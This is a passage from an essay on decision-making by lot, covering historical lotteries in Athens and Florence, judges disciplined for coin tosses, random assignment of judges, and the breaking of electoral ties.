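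Meyer and Rowan, unlike Elster, treat the aversion to lotteries as partly dependent on time and place. Athens filled most of its offices by lot, which is surprising if people everywhere need reasons. Elster can reply that people who saw God's will in the result believed there was a reason behind it, but he also says that the Athenian lottery, whatever its origin, became wholly secular. Athenians seem to have accepted it because it was the normal way to fill an office and suited their idea that almost any citizen could govern.

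Written reasons help people find mistakes and bias in decisions. An applicant who reads that the panel rejected her for having no teaching experience can point to the three years of teaching on her CV. Superiors can compare the reasons for different decisions and notice if a chair applies different standards to his friends. When a coin toss decides between two applicants, the loser can perhaps dispute the judgement that they were tied, but she has no other reasoning to correct.

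### Answering for a lottery

A chair can still take responsibility for a lottery. He can sign a note explaining why the committee considered the finalists too close to separate, why it excluded everyone else, and why it chose a draw over another meeting. If Carol then does badly, he can defend these decisions or admit that one was wrong. He cannot explain why Carol got the job instead of Alice, but if nothing the committee knew favoured either of them, no other method would have given him a truthful explanation. Elster considers honesty about this the basic reason for using lotteries.

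A lottery can even be used to keep reasons out of a decision. *On the usefulness of deliberate (but bounded) randomness in decision making*, an annotated bibliography, summarises the political theorist Peter Stone's argument in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) that lotteries have a "sanitizing effect" because they stop anyone from deciding on the basis of reasons. This is valuable when the reasons most likely to influence a decision are bad ones, such as friendship or prejudice. A chair who fears that his colleagues will favour a former student can give that fear as his reason for holding a draw.

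The losers may not want reasons either. In an interview, *When the lottery is fairer than rational choice* (Guénard and Landemore, 2008), Elster recalled a man who had phoned in to a radio programme. The man and his wife had applied to adopt a child and lost in a draw, and they felt much happier than if someone had judged them unfit to be parents. But in his lectures Elster also cites a study of the American draft lottery in which the losers tended to lose self-esteem, as if they had deserved their bad luck. He also doubts that an organisation could introduce a lottery merely to console people, because if it already had a cheap and reliable ranking, some of the losers would insist on the place they had earned.

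### Checking the draw

A chair who favours Alice could toss the coin alone and toss it again if Carol wins. Allowing one extra toss raises Alice's chance from ½ to ¾, and allowing two raises it to ⅞. Nobody could detect this from the result, since Alice would win a fair toss half the time. If the chair allowed himself one extra toss in each of 20 appointments, his favourites would win about 15. With fair tosses, they would win 15 or more only about 2 per cent of the time, so an auditor might become suspicious, but few committees make enough draws for such a check.

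An interview panel can cheat too, but it has to write down reasons that others can compare with the applications. A draw leaves no such reasons, so people can only judge it by what they saw at the time. The committee should therefore publish the names, the meaning of each result and the number of draws beforehand, and let the candidates watch. These precautions are easy to take, so the risk of cheating is a better argument against private draws than against lotteries in general. Honest organisers can still make mistakes. The American draft lottery of 1970 was badly mixed, though the organisers ran the next year's draw properly.

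In the fourteenth century, Florence filled its government by lot. Every three years or so, local bodies nominated several thousand candidates, and a committee of 144 voted on each of them by secret ballot. The names of those who won a two-thirds majority went into bags, and every two months officials drew a new government from the bags. Nobody announced who had passed the vote. Elster thinks this secrecy helped to keep the peace, because rejected men could still believe that their turn might come. They accepted the lottery only because they did not know that they had no chance of winning.

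### Effort and corruption

Committee members may stop deliberating if they know they can always fall back on a draw. The legal scholar John Coons thought judges would do something similar if the law allowed compromise verdicts. Deciding against a decent person is unpleasant, and he expected that if judges could avoid it, more and more cases would "begin to seem close". A committee can reduce this risk by making members vote before they may draw, as the Prince Edward supervisors did.

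In Florence, the people who screened candidates did apparently become careless. The historian Leonardo Bruni complained in the early fifteenth century that people gave less thought to those who might hold office at some uncertain date than to those about to take it, so that "many unworthy persons" got in. He also thought the lottery removed any motive for prudent conduct, since men no longer had to risk their reputations in an open election. Bruni was only one observer, but Elster finds the point convincing. He argues that nobody has an incentive to qualify for a post filled entirely at random, and that the pool of applicants for research grants would change if funders were known to award them that way. An heir who might not inherit the farm would have little reason to learn how to run it, and Elster suggests this may be why he has found no families that leave a whole estate to one heir by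 lot.

Screening candidates before the draw preserves part of the incentive to work hard. Suppose five candidates pass the screen and one gets the post by lot. If a candidate's work raises her chance of passing from 40 to 80 per cent, her chance of getting the post doubles from 8 to 16 per cent. Once she is sure to pass, she gains nothing by improving further. Dushnitsky and colleagues add that the best candidates may go elsewhere. A scientist who knows her idea is excellent will prefer a funder that tries to pick the best, which will leave the lottery with weaker ideas. If every funder drew lots, scientists would have a reason to submit several half-finished ideas instead of one good one.

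The same uncertainty can discourage corruption. Nobody in Florence knew who would hold office next, so no faction could bribe or threaten the next government in advance. Even Bruni conceded that the lottery had ended the frequent struggles between candidates. Elster points out that a lottery also stops officials from using appointments to reward friends or punish enemies, and gives applicants no reason to lobby them.

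Lotteries also remove the incentive to waste effort on meeting a criterion. Men in many societies have injured themselves to avoid military service, but this does not help if the army picks recruits by lot regardless of fitness. In American professional basketball, the team that finished last used to get first choice of new players. This gave weak teams a reason to lose, so by the time of Elster's lectures the league had introduced a lottery among the bottom teams.

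Elster thinks the balance between good and bad incentives depends on how honest people are and how complex their society is. Choosing officials by lot for short terms makes the worst outcome less bad, but also the best outcome less good, than letting them form lasting local ties. It therefore suits founders who follow David Hume's advice to design a government as if every official were a knave. Where officials have some public spirit, Elster expects the uncertainty to do more harm than good. Florence eventually compromised by drawing nearly half of its government from separate bags of names that the oligarchy had carefully chosen, and the system lasted another century.

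A single coin toss between two finalists should have little effect on how people prepare or whom they try to please. Alice and Carol have spent years preparing for a whole profession rather than for one department's draw. A national rule that filled every academic post by lot would be more likely to change both.

### Chance that nobody notices

Organisations that refuse to toss a coin accept a great deal of chance in other forms. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an audit of a large insurance company in which several underwriters, the employees who set premiums, independently priced the same realistic cases. The audit measured the difference between two underwriters' prices as a percentage of their average. Executives expected about 10 per cent, but the median difference was 55 per cent. If one underwriter quoted $9,500, another might quote $16,700.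 Among the employees who estimate the cost of claims, the median difference was 43 per cent. A customer deals with whichever underwriter is available, so the price depends heavily on chance, even though nobody chose to randomise it.

Chance affects other professional judgements. Dushnitsky and colleagues cite research suggesting that sunshine on the day can sway investments in young companies, and that assessments of research projects vary with reviewers' workload and the order in which they read proposals. Osterloh (2017) quotes a description of peer review as "largely a lottery".

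Hidden chance draws less blame partly because people rarely see the alternative. After a coin toss, everyone knows that the other candidate could just as easily have won, but the insurance customer gets one quote and never learns what another underwriter at the same firm would have charged. The underwriters don't find out either. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an "illusion of agreement", in which professionals find their own judgement reasonable and assume that their colleagues share it. Each quote also comes from a person who can explain it, so a dissatisfied customer has someone to argue with.

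Hindsight also makes the role of chance harder to see. Osterloh and Frey note that people readily find causes for events that were largely luck, and that managers tend to take credit for successes and blame failures on bad luck. A panel whose appointment turns out well will probably conclude that it chose well, even if a different panel would have appointed someone else who did equally well.

It is not entirely inconsistent to accept this and reject a coin toss, because judgements that vary can still contain information. Two underwriters may disagree about how much to charge a chemical plant and a bookshop, but both will presumably charge the plant more, whereas random prices would not reflect that difference. An organisation can also reduce the variation, for example by averaging several independent judgements, and has good reason to try that before resorting to a draw.

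This defence is weaker when the judgements no longer favour one option over another. Suppose half the professors in the department would choose Alice and half would choose Carol, and the panel consists of whoever is free on Tuesday. Before anyone knows who is free, each candidate may have an even chance, as with a coin toss, but nobody has checked the odds. If the professors usually free on Tuesdays prefer candidates who resemble themselves, Carol may be in a weighted lottery without knowing it, whereas an open draw would at least give her the chance the committee says she has.

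### Drawing lots from a shortlist

Osterloh and Frey argue that controlled randomness is often less irrational than uncontrolled bias, corruption and old boys' networks. They propose that companies choose top managers by lot from a shortlist drawn up by ordinary competition. The University of Basel used a similar method in the eighteenth century, filling professorships by lot from lists of three candidates.

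They expect a manager who knows that she owes her post partly to luck to be less arrogant and to find it harder to demand an enormous salary. The losing candidates should find it easier to work with her, because nobody has judged them inferior. They also expect more people to apply, including capable women, who on average avoid competitions more often than men do. Dushnitsky and colleagues predict the opposite for the strongest candidates, though both predictions could be right about different people.

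Some experimental evidence supports the effect on arrogance. *How to prevent leadership hubris* (2020), by Osterloh and three colleagues, reports a computerised laboratory experiment in which combining competition with a lottery significantly reduced the hubris of group leaders. However, leading a group in a laboratory is very different from running a company. Osterloh and Frey present the effect on women's applications as a prediction to test. It may not hold, because candidates would still have to compete for a place on the shortlist. Those who choose the shortlist could also fill it with their friends, and the draw would then only decide which friend got the job.

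The proposal also depends on the finalists being about equally good. Osterloh and Frey assume that the heads of prominent firms are similar in skill and differ in results largely because of circumstances. But in a large company even a small difference in skill can be expensive. If one of three finalists would earn the company £10 million more than either of the others, a draw would pass her over two times in three, at an expected cost of about £6.7 million. That would pay for many more interviews, so the board could not justify the draw by the cost of searching further. It would have to argue that more interviews would not reveal the best finalist, or that a manager chosen partly by luck would do the job better.

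## Why may courts assign judges by lot but not decide cases by lot?

American courts punish judges who decide a case by a coin toss or other draw (a merits lottery), but many of the same courts draw lots to choose which judge hears a case (an assignment lottery). Samaha found that a judge openly holds a merits lottery about once a decade, and that disciplinary bodies have condemned it every time.

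In the early 1980s Alan Friess, a criminal court judge in New York City, had to sentence a repeat offender in a pickpocketing case. According to Time magazine, he offered the man a coin toss, heads for 30 days in jail and tails for 20, and it came up tails. The state's Commission on Judicial Conduct barred Friess from office. It explained that "a court of law is not a game of chance", that the public expects reasoned rulings, and that he had undermined respect for the judiciary. Friess had been censured the year before for inviting a murder suspect he had released to stay overnight at his home, and this may have counted against him. The coin toss was also pointless as a way of splitting the difference, since he could presumably have imposed its average sentence of 25 days outright.

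Helen Brown, a family court judge in Detroit, tossed a coin to settle a smaller matter. The Michigan Supreme Court's *In Re Brown* (2003) describes a December 2001 hearing between a divorced father and the maternal grandparents who had temporary custody of his two children. They disagreed about who would have the children on Christmas Eve and who on Christmas Day, and earlier court orders conflicted. Brown urged them to agree. When they could not, she said it was nothing more than a coin flip and took out a coin, although the grandfather and his lawyer protested. The father called heads and won Christmas Eve.

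The court publicly censured Brown, with her consent, and she promised never to decide a disputed issue by coin toss again. The censure also covered her part in a charity's fundraising. The court adopted findings that she had departed from "the usual and accepted methods of doing justice" and eroded public confidence. One justice added that Brown had based a decision on chance instead of law and reason, and that press coverage had damaged trust in the courts.

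According to the same findings, the two sides had equally compelling arguments, but Brown was wrong to toss a coin "instead of just issuing a decision". If she had picked the father, she would probably not have been charged over the Christmas decision, though the grandparents would have had no better explanation of why they lost. Samaha points out that nobody accused Brown of laziness or misunderstanding the arguments.

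A judge can be disciplined for merely appearing to decide by chance. In 1976 Louisiana's highest court censured a judge who had tossed coins in criminal cases, although he said he had already made up his mind. In 2007 the Virginia Supreme Court removed James Shull from the bench. Courthouse News reports that he had tossed a coin to settle a dispute between parents, partly to show them that his own award would be just as random. He had also asked an abuse victim to lower her trousers in court to show her wounds, so his removal is weak evidence of the usual penalty for a coin toss.

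### Juries that draw lots

Juries may not decide by lot either, but the law makes it hard to prove that they have. In *Cluggage v. Swan*, a Pennsylvania case of 1811, Judge Yeates wrote that deciding a contested case by lot "must be reprobated by every honest man", but that courts should not admit jurors' own testimony that they had drawn lots. In 1785, the English judge Lord Mansfield had likewise refused to hear two jurors who swore that their jury had tossed up for the verdict, though he would have accepted evidence from someone who saw it through a window.

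The modern American version is Rule 606(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. When someone challenges a verdict, the rule bars jurors from testifying about what happened in their deliberations. It makes exceptions for outside information, outside influence and mistakes on the verdict form, and in 2017 the Supreme Court added one for clear statements of racial bias. A jury's coin toss fits none of these exceptions. Some states are less strict, including California, where a juror's sworn statement can prove that the jury decided by chance.

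The usual defence of the rule is that it keeps verdicts final and stops losing parties from pestering jurors for evidence. These are good reasons, but the rule also means that a federal jury can toss a coin with little risk to its verdict if no outsider is watching. Juries usually give no reasons, so the verdict would not reveal the coin toss either.

### How courts avoid needing a coin

Courts have rules for many of the ties that might otherwise tempt a judge to flip a coin, though Brown had none for the Christmas Eve dispute. A plaintiff in a civil case must show that her claim is more likely than not to be right, so she loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. If an appeal court splits equally, the lower court's judgment stands. The US Supreme Court has allowed states to require a death sentence when the arguments for and against it are in balance. These rules are deterministic, but each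 favours one side, and someone has to justify that.

Lots have one accepted use in deciding cases. When joint owners of land cannot agree how to divide it, courts in some American states may split it into plots of roughly equal value and allocate them by lot. The owners have similar claims, they can trade plots afterwards, and state law sometimes expressly authorises the draw.

Judges object to chance mainly in their own rulings and are fairly relaxed about lotteries that other officials run. Samaha found almost no case in which a court struck down an official decision because it had been deliberately randomised. A Minnesota court let Minneapolis use a lottery to choose which 800 of more than 2,000 qualified applicants for 20 firefighting jobs could take the competitive tests. In 1969 a federal judge took seriously a complaint that the Vietnam draft lottery was not random enough. However,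 four Supreme Court justices have suggested that courts might step in if an official tossed a coin to decide on clemency.

### Drawing the judge

A clerk in the federal court for the Southern District of New York assigns cases to judges at random in public view, and the parties may ask to watch. The court had 28 authorised judgeships and more than 17,000 new cases in 2007. Federal appeal courts, many state courts and some government agencies also assign cases at random, though most allow exceptions, for instance to keep related cases together.

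The main attraction of assigning judges by lot is that nobody can choose the judge. Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern (2019), in *Assessing randomness in case assignment*, describe the draw as a firewall between the parties and the court. After prosecutors in Louisiana found a way to pick their judges through the court calendar, the state's highest court recommended random assignment as a remedy.

A party can still manipulate a draw if it gets more than one try. Some lawyers used to file the same complaint several times and drop the copies that went to unsympathetic judges. If a quarter of the judges are sympathetic, one filing has a 25 per cent chance of reaching one of them, while five filings have about a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of reaching at least one. Secrecy is another weakness. Marcondes and colleagues report that Brazil's Supreme Court assigned its cases by a procedure that the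 parties could neither see nor audit, even as it heard the country's biggest corruption cases.

Assigning a judge by lot can amount to deciding the case by lot. Suppose a court has two judges, and judge A would grant a certain claim while judge B would refuse it. If the court picks the judge by a fair draw, the claimant has a 50 per cent chance of winning, the same as if a judge had tossed a coin. Samaha's puzzle is why the legal system punishes judges who decide cases by lot when it assigns judges by lot every day.

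Assigning judges by lot differs from deciding cases by lot in cases on which the judges agree. Suppose that, of 100 claims, two judges would both grant 40, both refuse another 40, and disagree about the remaining 20.

| Claims | Expected wins if the court draws the judge | Expected wins if a coin decides every claim |
|---|---|---|
| 40 that both judges would grant | 40 | 20 |
| 40 that both judges would refuse | 0 | 20 |
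| 20 on which they disagree | 10 | 10 |
| All 100 | 50 | 50 |

The total is the same, but the coin gives the wrong result in about 40 of the 80 cases on which both judges agree, while the assignment lottery affects only the 20 disputed cases. This is a strong argument against tossing a coin in every case, which nobody proposes. Tossing a coin only in the 20 disputed cases would give every claimant the same chance as the assignment lottery does.

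In practice she could not easily tell which cases those were. Judge A may find a claim obviously good and Judge B may find it obviously bad, so neither would think of tossing a coin. Assigning judges by lot therefore randomises the outcomes of cases that look easy to whoever hears them, whereas Brown tossed her coin over a question she could not settle.

Judges can disagree about a large number of cases. Samaha cites a study of immigration judges in New York City whose rates of granting asylum ranged from 5 to 90 per cent. If the judges at the two extremes saw similar applications, they would disagree about at least 85 in every 100. Immigration courts assign cases by rotation, not by lot, but the effect is much the same for an applicant who cannot foresee her place in the queue.

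A litigant who draws an unsympathetic judge still gets a hearing. Coons thought that random assignment, unlike a coin toss on the merits, preserves the chance to persuade a rational person. The judge also has to follow precedent and often has to give reasons, which the loser can attack on appeal. Samaha accepts that appeals and precedent reduce the influence of the draw. He doubts that giving reasons settles the matter, because the court gives the losing party no reason for the choice of judge, which may have decided her case. But if the judge has an open mind, the chance to persuade is a real advantage over a coin toss.

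### A ban for fallible judges

Samaha tries to justify letting courts assign judges by lot but not decide cases that way, and begins with the ban on deciding cases by lot. He thinks that in an ideal world courts would decide some cases by lot, and that Brown's toss deserved encouragement more than rebuke. But in practice judges need a rule that they can follow and others can enforce. Requiring them always to toss a coin would be a disaster, because a baseless claim for $100,000 would be worth $50,000 to anyone willing to file it, and the courts would fill with such claims. A simple rule therefore has to be a ban.

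Courts could instead let judges toss a coin when they are truly undecided after a reasonable effort. This standard is vague, and Samaha worries that lazy judges would find too many cases close, much as the legal scholar John Coons worried about compromise verdicts. Nobody could easily check how hard the judges had tried. If genuine ties are rare, the benefit of allowing coin tosses is too small to justify that risk. A ban may also encourage judges to work harder on difficult cases, and it reassures people that at least one branch of government will give them a reasoned answer.

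Samaha himself acknowledges drawbacks to the ban on deciding cases by lot. A judge who is not allowed to admit that she is undecided may invent a decisive reason, as Elster says people often do, or stick to her first impression to avoid discovering how close the case is. A preference she ought to ignore, such as favouring older couples over single fathers, may then break the tie without her or anyone else noticing.

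The argument about public trust is harder to assess. Samaha relies on what disciplinary bodies believe about public opinion, and those bodies had no survey to go on. Experiments by Keren and Teigen suggest that the bodies are probably right, since most people rejected a coin toss even when they thought the arguments were equal. Such hostility would support the ban but also make it less necessary, because few judges who care about their reputation would toss a coin, and the danger of overuse would be small. Samaha recognises this difficulty and calls the ban understandable without claiming that it is plainly best.

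Even if the ban is right, breaking it need not end a judge's career. Legislators can permit lotteries for a narrow class of disputes, as they have for land partition, and they could do the same for holiday schedules when both parents have good claims. An appeal would be little help in such cases, because Christmas would usually be over before another court could hear it.

### Sharing out good judges

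Samaha defends assignment lotteries from the litigants' point of view. Litigants cannot all have the best judge, because excellent judges are scarce and one judge cannot hear every case. A lottery gives each litigant the same chance of getting the best judge.

This argument works reasonably well for differences in political outlook, where people disagree about which judges are better, but it is less convincing for differences in skill. Suppose one judge decides 90 per cent of tax cases correctly but only 70 per cent of family cases, and another judge does the reverse. If the court has equal numbers of tax and family cases and assigns them at random, the judges will decide 80 per cent correctly on average. If it sends the tax cases to the first judge and the family cases to the second, they will decide 90 per cent correctly. Every litigant then has a better chance of a correct ruling, so it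 is hard to see why random assignment would be fairer.

Samaha concedes that random assignment tends to increase errors. He suggests a compromise in which a court sorts its judges by the kinds of case they suit, then draws among those suited to the case. Assignment would be less random, but the draw would still prevent anyone from handpicking the judge. If a chief judge instead matched every case to a colleague, she would have to decide who is good at what, and her colleagues might suspect her of steering cases to her allies.

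### Respecting the appointments

The next premise is that random assignment respects the process that appointed the judges. The president and the Senate choose the mix of federal judges, and a lottery passes that mix on to litigants. If 60 per cent of a trial court's judges take a broad view of some right, then 60 per cent of litigants can expect such a judge. On this view, anyone who dislikes the mix should object to the appointments.

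Samaha admits that this reasoning is "parasitic", since the lottery can be no better than the appointments behind it. If presidents appoint poor judges, or one party happens to fill most of the vacancies, the case assignments will reflect that. The reasoning is also weaker for officials such as immigration judges, who do not go through the Senate. Still, it is a good reason to be wary of other systems. An unelected chief judge who assigns cases at her own discretion can quietly undo what the appointing politicians decided.

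### Learning from the draw

Finally, random assignment creates a natural experiment. If chance gives every judge a similar mix of cases, large differences in their rulings probably come from the judges themselves. Researchers can then measure how much judges' skill and politics affect rulings, and politicians can use the results when they choose new judges. The asylum figures would be much weaker evidence of differences between judges if applicants had picked their own.

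This is more a useful by-product than a justification. Courts did not adopt lotteries to study themselves, and litigants never agreed to take part. A court could also learn a good deal by randomising only a fraction of its cases and assigning the rest by skill. Samaha acknowledges that scholars may overvalue the information, and that solving a problem the experiment reveals may mean ending the experiment. He uses this argument mainly as a tiebreaker between systems that are otherwise close. The experiment also requires an honest draw, which outsiders can check only if the court publishes how the draw works.

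Samaha acknowledges that none of these three arguments requires a ban on merits lotteries. His separate defences of assigning judges by lot and of refusing to decide cases by lot are both plausible, but the two practices remain in tension, since a claimant who lost only because she drew judge B still lost by chance.

### Slot machine justice

Hasday (2000), in *Ending the Reign of Slot Machine Justice*, thinks it is unacceptable for the federal appeal courts to pick three judges at random for each case. The courts use panels because it would be impracticable for all the judges to hear every case. In his view, winning depends too much on which three judges are picked, and the system makes the law less predictable and allows unrepresentative panels to set extreme precedents.

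Hasday's charge is strongest where a court is closely divided, and such cases often set important precedents. Suppose an appeal court has twelve judges, of whom seven would rule for the claimant and five against. The whole court would find for her, but a randomly drawn panel of three would rule against her 36 per cent of the time, because only 140 of the 220 possible panels contain at least two of her seven supporters. If ten of the twelve judges supported her, she would lose only if the panel included both of the others, which happens less than 5 per cent of the time.

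The example also qualifies Samaha's claim that a lottery passes on the mix of judges that politicians chose. Seven judges out of twelve are 58 per cent of the court, but they control 64 per cent of the panels. Drawing more judges for each case would favour the majority even more and leave less to luck. Ancient Athens used far larger panels than any modern appeal court could staff. Marcondes and colleagues describe courts of 501 citizens, who were drawn by lot and voted by secret ballot without discussing the case. If 55 per cent of citizens would favour one side, a single juror drawn at random has a 55 per cent chance of supporting it, but the majority of a jury of 501 has about a 99 per cent chance of doing so.

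Hasday would assign judges according to both parties' preferences. If each side can avoid the judges it most fears, those with extreme views should get fewer cases, and he expects rulings to come close to what the average panel would decide. Parties to an arbitration already use a similar method, often ranking or rejecting names on a list, and 19 states let litigants reject the first judge assigned to them.

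Samaha considers this kind of system the strongest rival to the lottery, but he has several doubts. If popular judges get more cases, a lazy judge could cut his workload by becoming unpopular. If every judge must hear the same number, the parties' preferences can have only a limited effect. Litigants also want to win, so a party with a weak case may prefer a judge who understands the law badly, and bargaining between the two sides could produce a mediocre choice. The rulings also affect many people who had no say in choosing the judge. A court could test these predictions about litigants' behaviour by trying Hasday's system in some of its cases.

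### Why rulings may look like coin tosses

Kellogg Insight's *Is It a Coin Flip or Is It Justice?* (2025) reports a game-theory model by Leo Katz and Alvaro Sandroni, called "The Judging Game", in which judges' rulings can look random even when the judges are doing their job well. When both sides can see who will win, they settle out of court to save the expense of a trial. The cases that remain tend to be evenly balanced, so even a conscientious judge's ruling may depend on a slight bias or on nothing in particular.

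But a judge who knew that every case was balanced would have no reason to examine cases carefully, since effort would not lead her to a better answer. If litigants realised that she was not taking care, people with hopeless cases would go to trial hoping to get lucky, and she would have to take care again to avoid obvious mistakes. Katz and Sandroni find that the process settles where the judge takes some care and the courts hear a mixture of hard and easy cases.

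Suppose, for example, that a man plainly owes $100,000 and fighting the claim would cost him $10,000. The judge will always rule against him if she is attentive, but will rule for him half the time if she is not. If she is attentive in 80 per cent of trials, the man's chance of winning is ½ × 0.2 = 10 per cent. That chance is worth $10,000, which is what the trial would cost him, so he has nothing to gain by fighting. If she were attentive any less often, he would fight.

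Suppose the judge considers an obvious mistake ten times as bad as the effort of paying attention to a trial. If a fifth of her trials are easy cases, ignoring the details of a trial leads to an obvious mistake with probability 0.2 × ½ = 10 per cent. On average, ignoring the details is then exactly as bad for her as paying attention, so she has no reason to change her behaviour either. As with the inspector and the thief, each side is responding to the odds the other sets.

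Out of 100 trials in this example, 80 could go either way. Of the 20 easy ones, the judge hears 16 attentively and gets about half of the other four wrong. Most of the court's rulings would look like coin tosses to an observer, even though it makes an obvious mistake in only about two trials out of 100 and most people with hopeless cases never come to court. Sandroni even says that more arbitrariness means a better system.

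That goes too far as a general rule, because incompetent or biased judges can also produce rulings that look arbitrary. The explanation also depends on the parties being able to settle, so it fits ordinary disputes about money much better than asylum claims. An asylum seeker usually cannot compromise out of court, so the selection of balanced cases is unlikely to account for grant rates ranging from 5 to 90 per cent.

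Sandroni does not recommend that judges toss coins, and the model gives some support to the ban on doing so. In the model, people with hopeless cases settle because they expect the judge to recognise how weak their case is. If judges could openly toss a coin whenever they found a case hard, more of those people might go to court instead of settling.

### Proposals for more chance

Some writers nevertheless want courts to use more lotteries. Elster defends deciding some custody disputes by lot, when it is uncertain which parent would be better and a long fight would probably hurt the child. As with the hiring committee's extra interviews, a full inquiry is worthwhile only if the better chance of a right answer helps the child more than months of conflict hurt them.

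The main objection is that tossing a coin for a child looks frivolous or cynical. Brown lost her reputation over one Christmas Eve, which suggests that this objection can be decisive. A parent who expects to lose a full inquiry would also have a strong incentive to prolong the dispute until it looked like a tie. A court would first have to establish that both parents were fit and closely matched, and the parents would fight over that instead.

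In *The lottery docket*, Epps and Ortman (2018) propose that the US Supreme Court hear some cases drawn at random from the final judgments of the federal appeal courts, with the justices still deciding who wins. The Court now chooses almost all of its own cases and looks for ones it considers important, often because lower courts disagree. Adding random cases would show the justices how the law works in ordinary cases, and lower courts could no longer assume that nobody would ever review their routine decisions.

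The obvious objection is that the justices would spend scarce time on unimportant cases. Epps and Ortman reply that this is partly intended, because routine appeals matter to the legal system as a whole. Their argument about accountability seems weaker. If the appeal courts issued 40,000 final judgments a year and the Supreme Court drew 20 of them, each would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection. A careless judge could easily ignore that risk. The justices might still learn a lot from 20 ordinary cases if they didn't rush through them.

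The third proposal would use a lottery to bring back jury trials. In the two years to March 2019, only 2 per cent of American federal defendants had one, and nearly all convictions came from guilty pleas. *The Trial Lottery* (Brennan-Marquez, Brown and Henderson, 2021) proposes that courts randomly select some cases in which the defendant has agreed to plead guilty and send them to a jury anyway. It suggests a quota so that juries decide perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of criminal cases. A defendant convicted at such a trial could not be punished more heavily than the plea allowed.

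They expect prosecutors to bargain more fairly if any deal might end in a trial where they have to prove their case. Random selection would also audit the police and prosecutors, much like a tax spot check, because they could not predict which investigations a jury would examine. A prosecutor who could choose the cases would naturally choose the strongest. More citizens would also serve on juries.

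The main objection is that a trial is a burden even when it doesn't lead to a heavier sentence. Many defendants plead guilty to get the matter over with or to avoid hearing the details in public, and victims may have to testify in a case they thought was finished. The court could let people opt out, but if those with the most to hide opted out, the audit would miss the cases that most need examining. Prosecutors might also demand harsher pleas to make up for the risk of an acquittal, and defendants who were never drawn for trial would then serve longer sentences because of the lottery.

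## Why is chance accepted for breaking ties?

In 2015 a coin toss decided a seat in the legislature of Prince Edward Island, a Canadian province. Pundit's *What if your MP was decided on the flip of a coin?*, a post on a New Zealand politics blog, reports that a judge's recount left the sitting member, Alan McIsaac, and his main opponent, Mary Ellen McInnis, with 1,173 votes each. The province had required a coin toss for tied elections since 2008. Officials had already assigned heads to the candidate whose name came first alphabetically, McInnis. The coin came up tails, and McIsaac kept his seat.

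This toss did not override anyone's reasons, because everyone had agreed beforehand that the candidate with more votes would win, and a careful count showed that neither had more. People who thought McInnis the better candidate had already acted on that opinion by voting for her. Votes were the only measure that counted, and with the two tied, choosing by chance could not elect the candidate with fewer.

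A committee that cannot choose between Alice and Carol has a weaker case for tossing a coin, because its members have never agreed on a measure. Elster points out that when a group calls candidates equally good, it presupposes an objective way of measuring goodness, such as votes or a points system. If the department had promised the job to whoever scored higher in a test, and both scored 84, a coin toss would look much like the one in Prince Edward Island. Without such a promise, any member who dislikes the toss can suggest another criterion and argue that there are still reasons to prefer one candidate.

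New Zealand's Electoral Act also settles tied district races by lot, but only after a judge has recounted the votes. No election had needed the rule when Pundit described it, though one district came within nine votes of a tie in 2011. Equality by Lot (2012), a blog about choosing by lot, quotes an article saying that many American states settle tied races with cards, straws or a coin. The blog adds that such articles usually treat the coin toss as a bad way to break a tie, but better than the alternatives.

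American states have not all used chance to break electoral ties. When Elster surveyed the rules in 1987, South Dakota broke ties in congressional elections by lot, Tennessee let the governor choose, and Massachusetts elected nobody and proceeded as if the incumbent had died in office. Virginia also breaks ties by drawing lots. Control of its House of Delegates depended on a tied race from the 2017 election. In January 2018 an official drew the Republican's name from a bowl, and his party kept a majority of 51 seats to 49.

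### Other ways to break a tie

Most organisations break ties by a deterministic rule or by voting again. All of these methods favour somebody.

| Method | Who gains | How someone could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Chair's casting vote | The chair's side | Get an ally made chair |
| A tied motion fails | Opponents of change | Word the motion so that its failure gives the desired result |
| Seniority | Long-serving members | Stay in the post |
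| Alphabetical order | People with names early in the alphabet | Choose the name, where this is possible |
| A new vote | The side that can bring its supporters out twice | Spend more on the second campaign |
| Lot | Nobody, before the draw | Rig the draw, or play for a tie |

A casting vote gives the chair of a small group much more influence. Suppose a committee has ten members, including the chair, who vote independently and are equally likely to go either way. If a fair lot breaks ties, each member gets the result they voted for about 62 per cent of the time. If the chair instead breaks ties with a second vote, this rises to 75 per cent for the chair and falls to 61 per cent for everyone else. Each of the others loses little, which may be why committees put up with the arrangement.

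A chair can give up this advantage by following the same principle in every tie. In July 1974 the Speaker of the British House of Commons and his deputy had to break several ties, and newspapers and politicians said that they had voted for the government. Hansard (1974), the official record of debates, reports the Speaker's reply that they had voted for the bill as it had left the committee and against all proposed changes, and would have voted against government amendments too. He believed that a change to a bill needs a real majority, which a casting vote cannot provide.

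This makes the Speaker impartial between parties, but it gives an advantage to whoever wrote the current version. The wording of a motion can matter just as much. Suppose a board is evenly split over whether to keep its accountants. Since a tied motion fails, the accountants go if the motion is to renew their contract and stay if the motion is to end it. The members' opinions are the same in both cases, so the result depends on who drafted the agenda.

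Alphabetical order has nothing to do with merit, but it can treat social groups differently because names are not spread evenly across them. Elster reports that the faulty jury selection in Atlantic City sorted people by the fifth letter of their surnames. This grouped Wiseman with Feldman and Ferarro with Dinardo, so some panels had many Jewish or Italian names. Alphabetical order also favours the same person whenever the same two people tie. If Adams and Young tie for ten small grants over their careers, alphabetical order gives all ten to Adams, while a fair lot would do so about once in a thousand cases.

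Seniority is harder to manipulate, and it rarely leaves a second tie. Under Sweden's current parliamentary law, published as SFS (2014), the senior member is the person present who has served longest, or the eldest if two have served equally long. Few people would object to this rule for a ceremonial role, but using it to decide a seat or a promotion would add to the advantages of people who already have the most experience and influence.

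Criteria other than chance are always available for breaking ties. Elster cites a proposal to pick the tallest, the most beautiful or the ugliest of the tied candidates. He replies that people would waste effort cultivating any trait they could change, and that most traits are linked to advantages elsewhere. Tall and beautiful people already tend to earn more, for example, while preferring short and ugly people would endorse the prejudice that makes those traits a handicap. Drawing lots doesn't raise these objections, and it stands out among the possible criteria as simple and usable everywhere.

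Holding a second election after a tie seems the most democratic solution, but it would not reveal who really won the first. Fewer people usually vote the second time, and they already know who won the national election. The result would measure the district's opinion a few weeks later, which may be worth knowing. According to Pundit, seven Canadian provinces and territories held a new election after a tie, as did Canada at the federal level, while three used chance, two let the local returning officer decide, and one left the seat vacant.

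### How often votes tie

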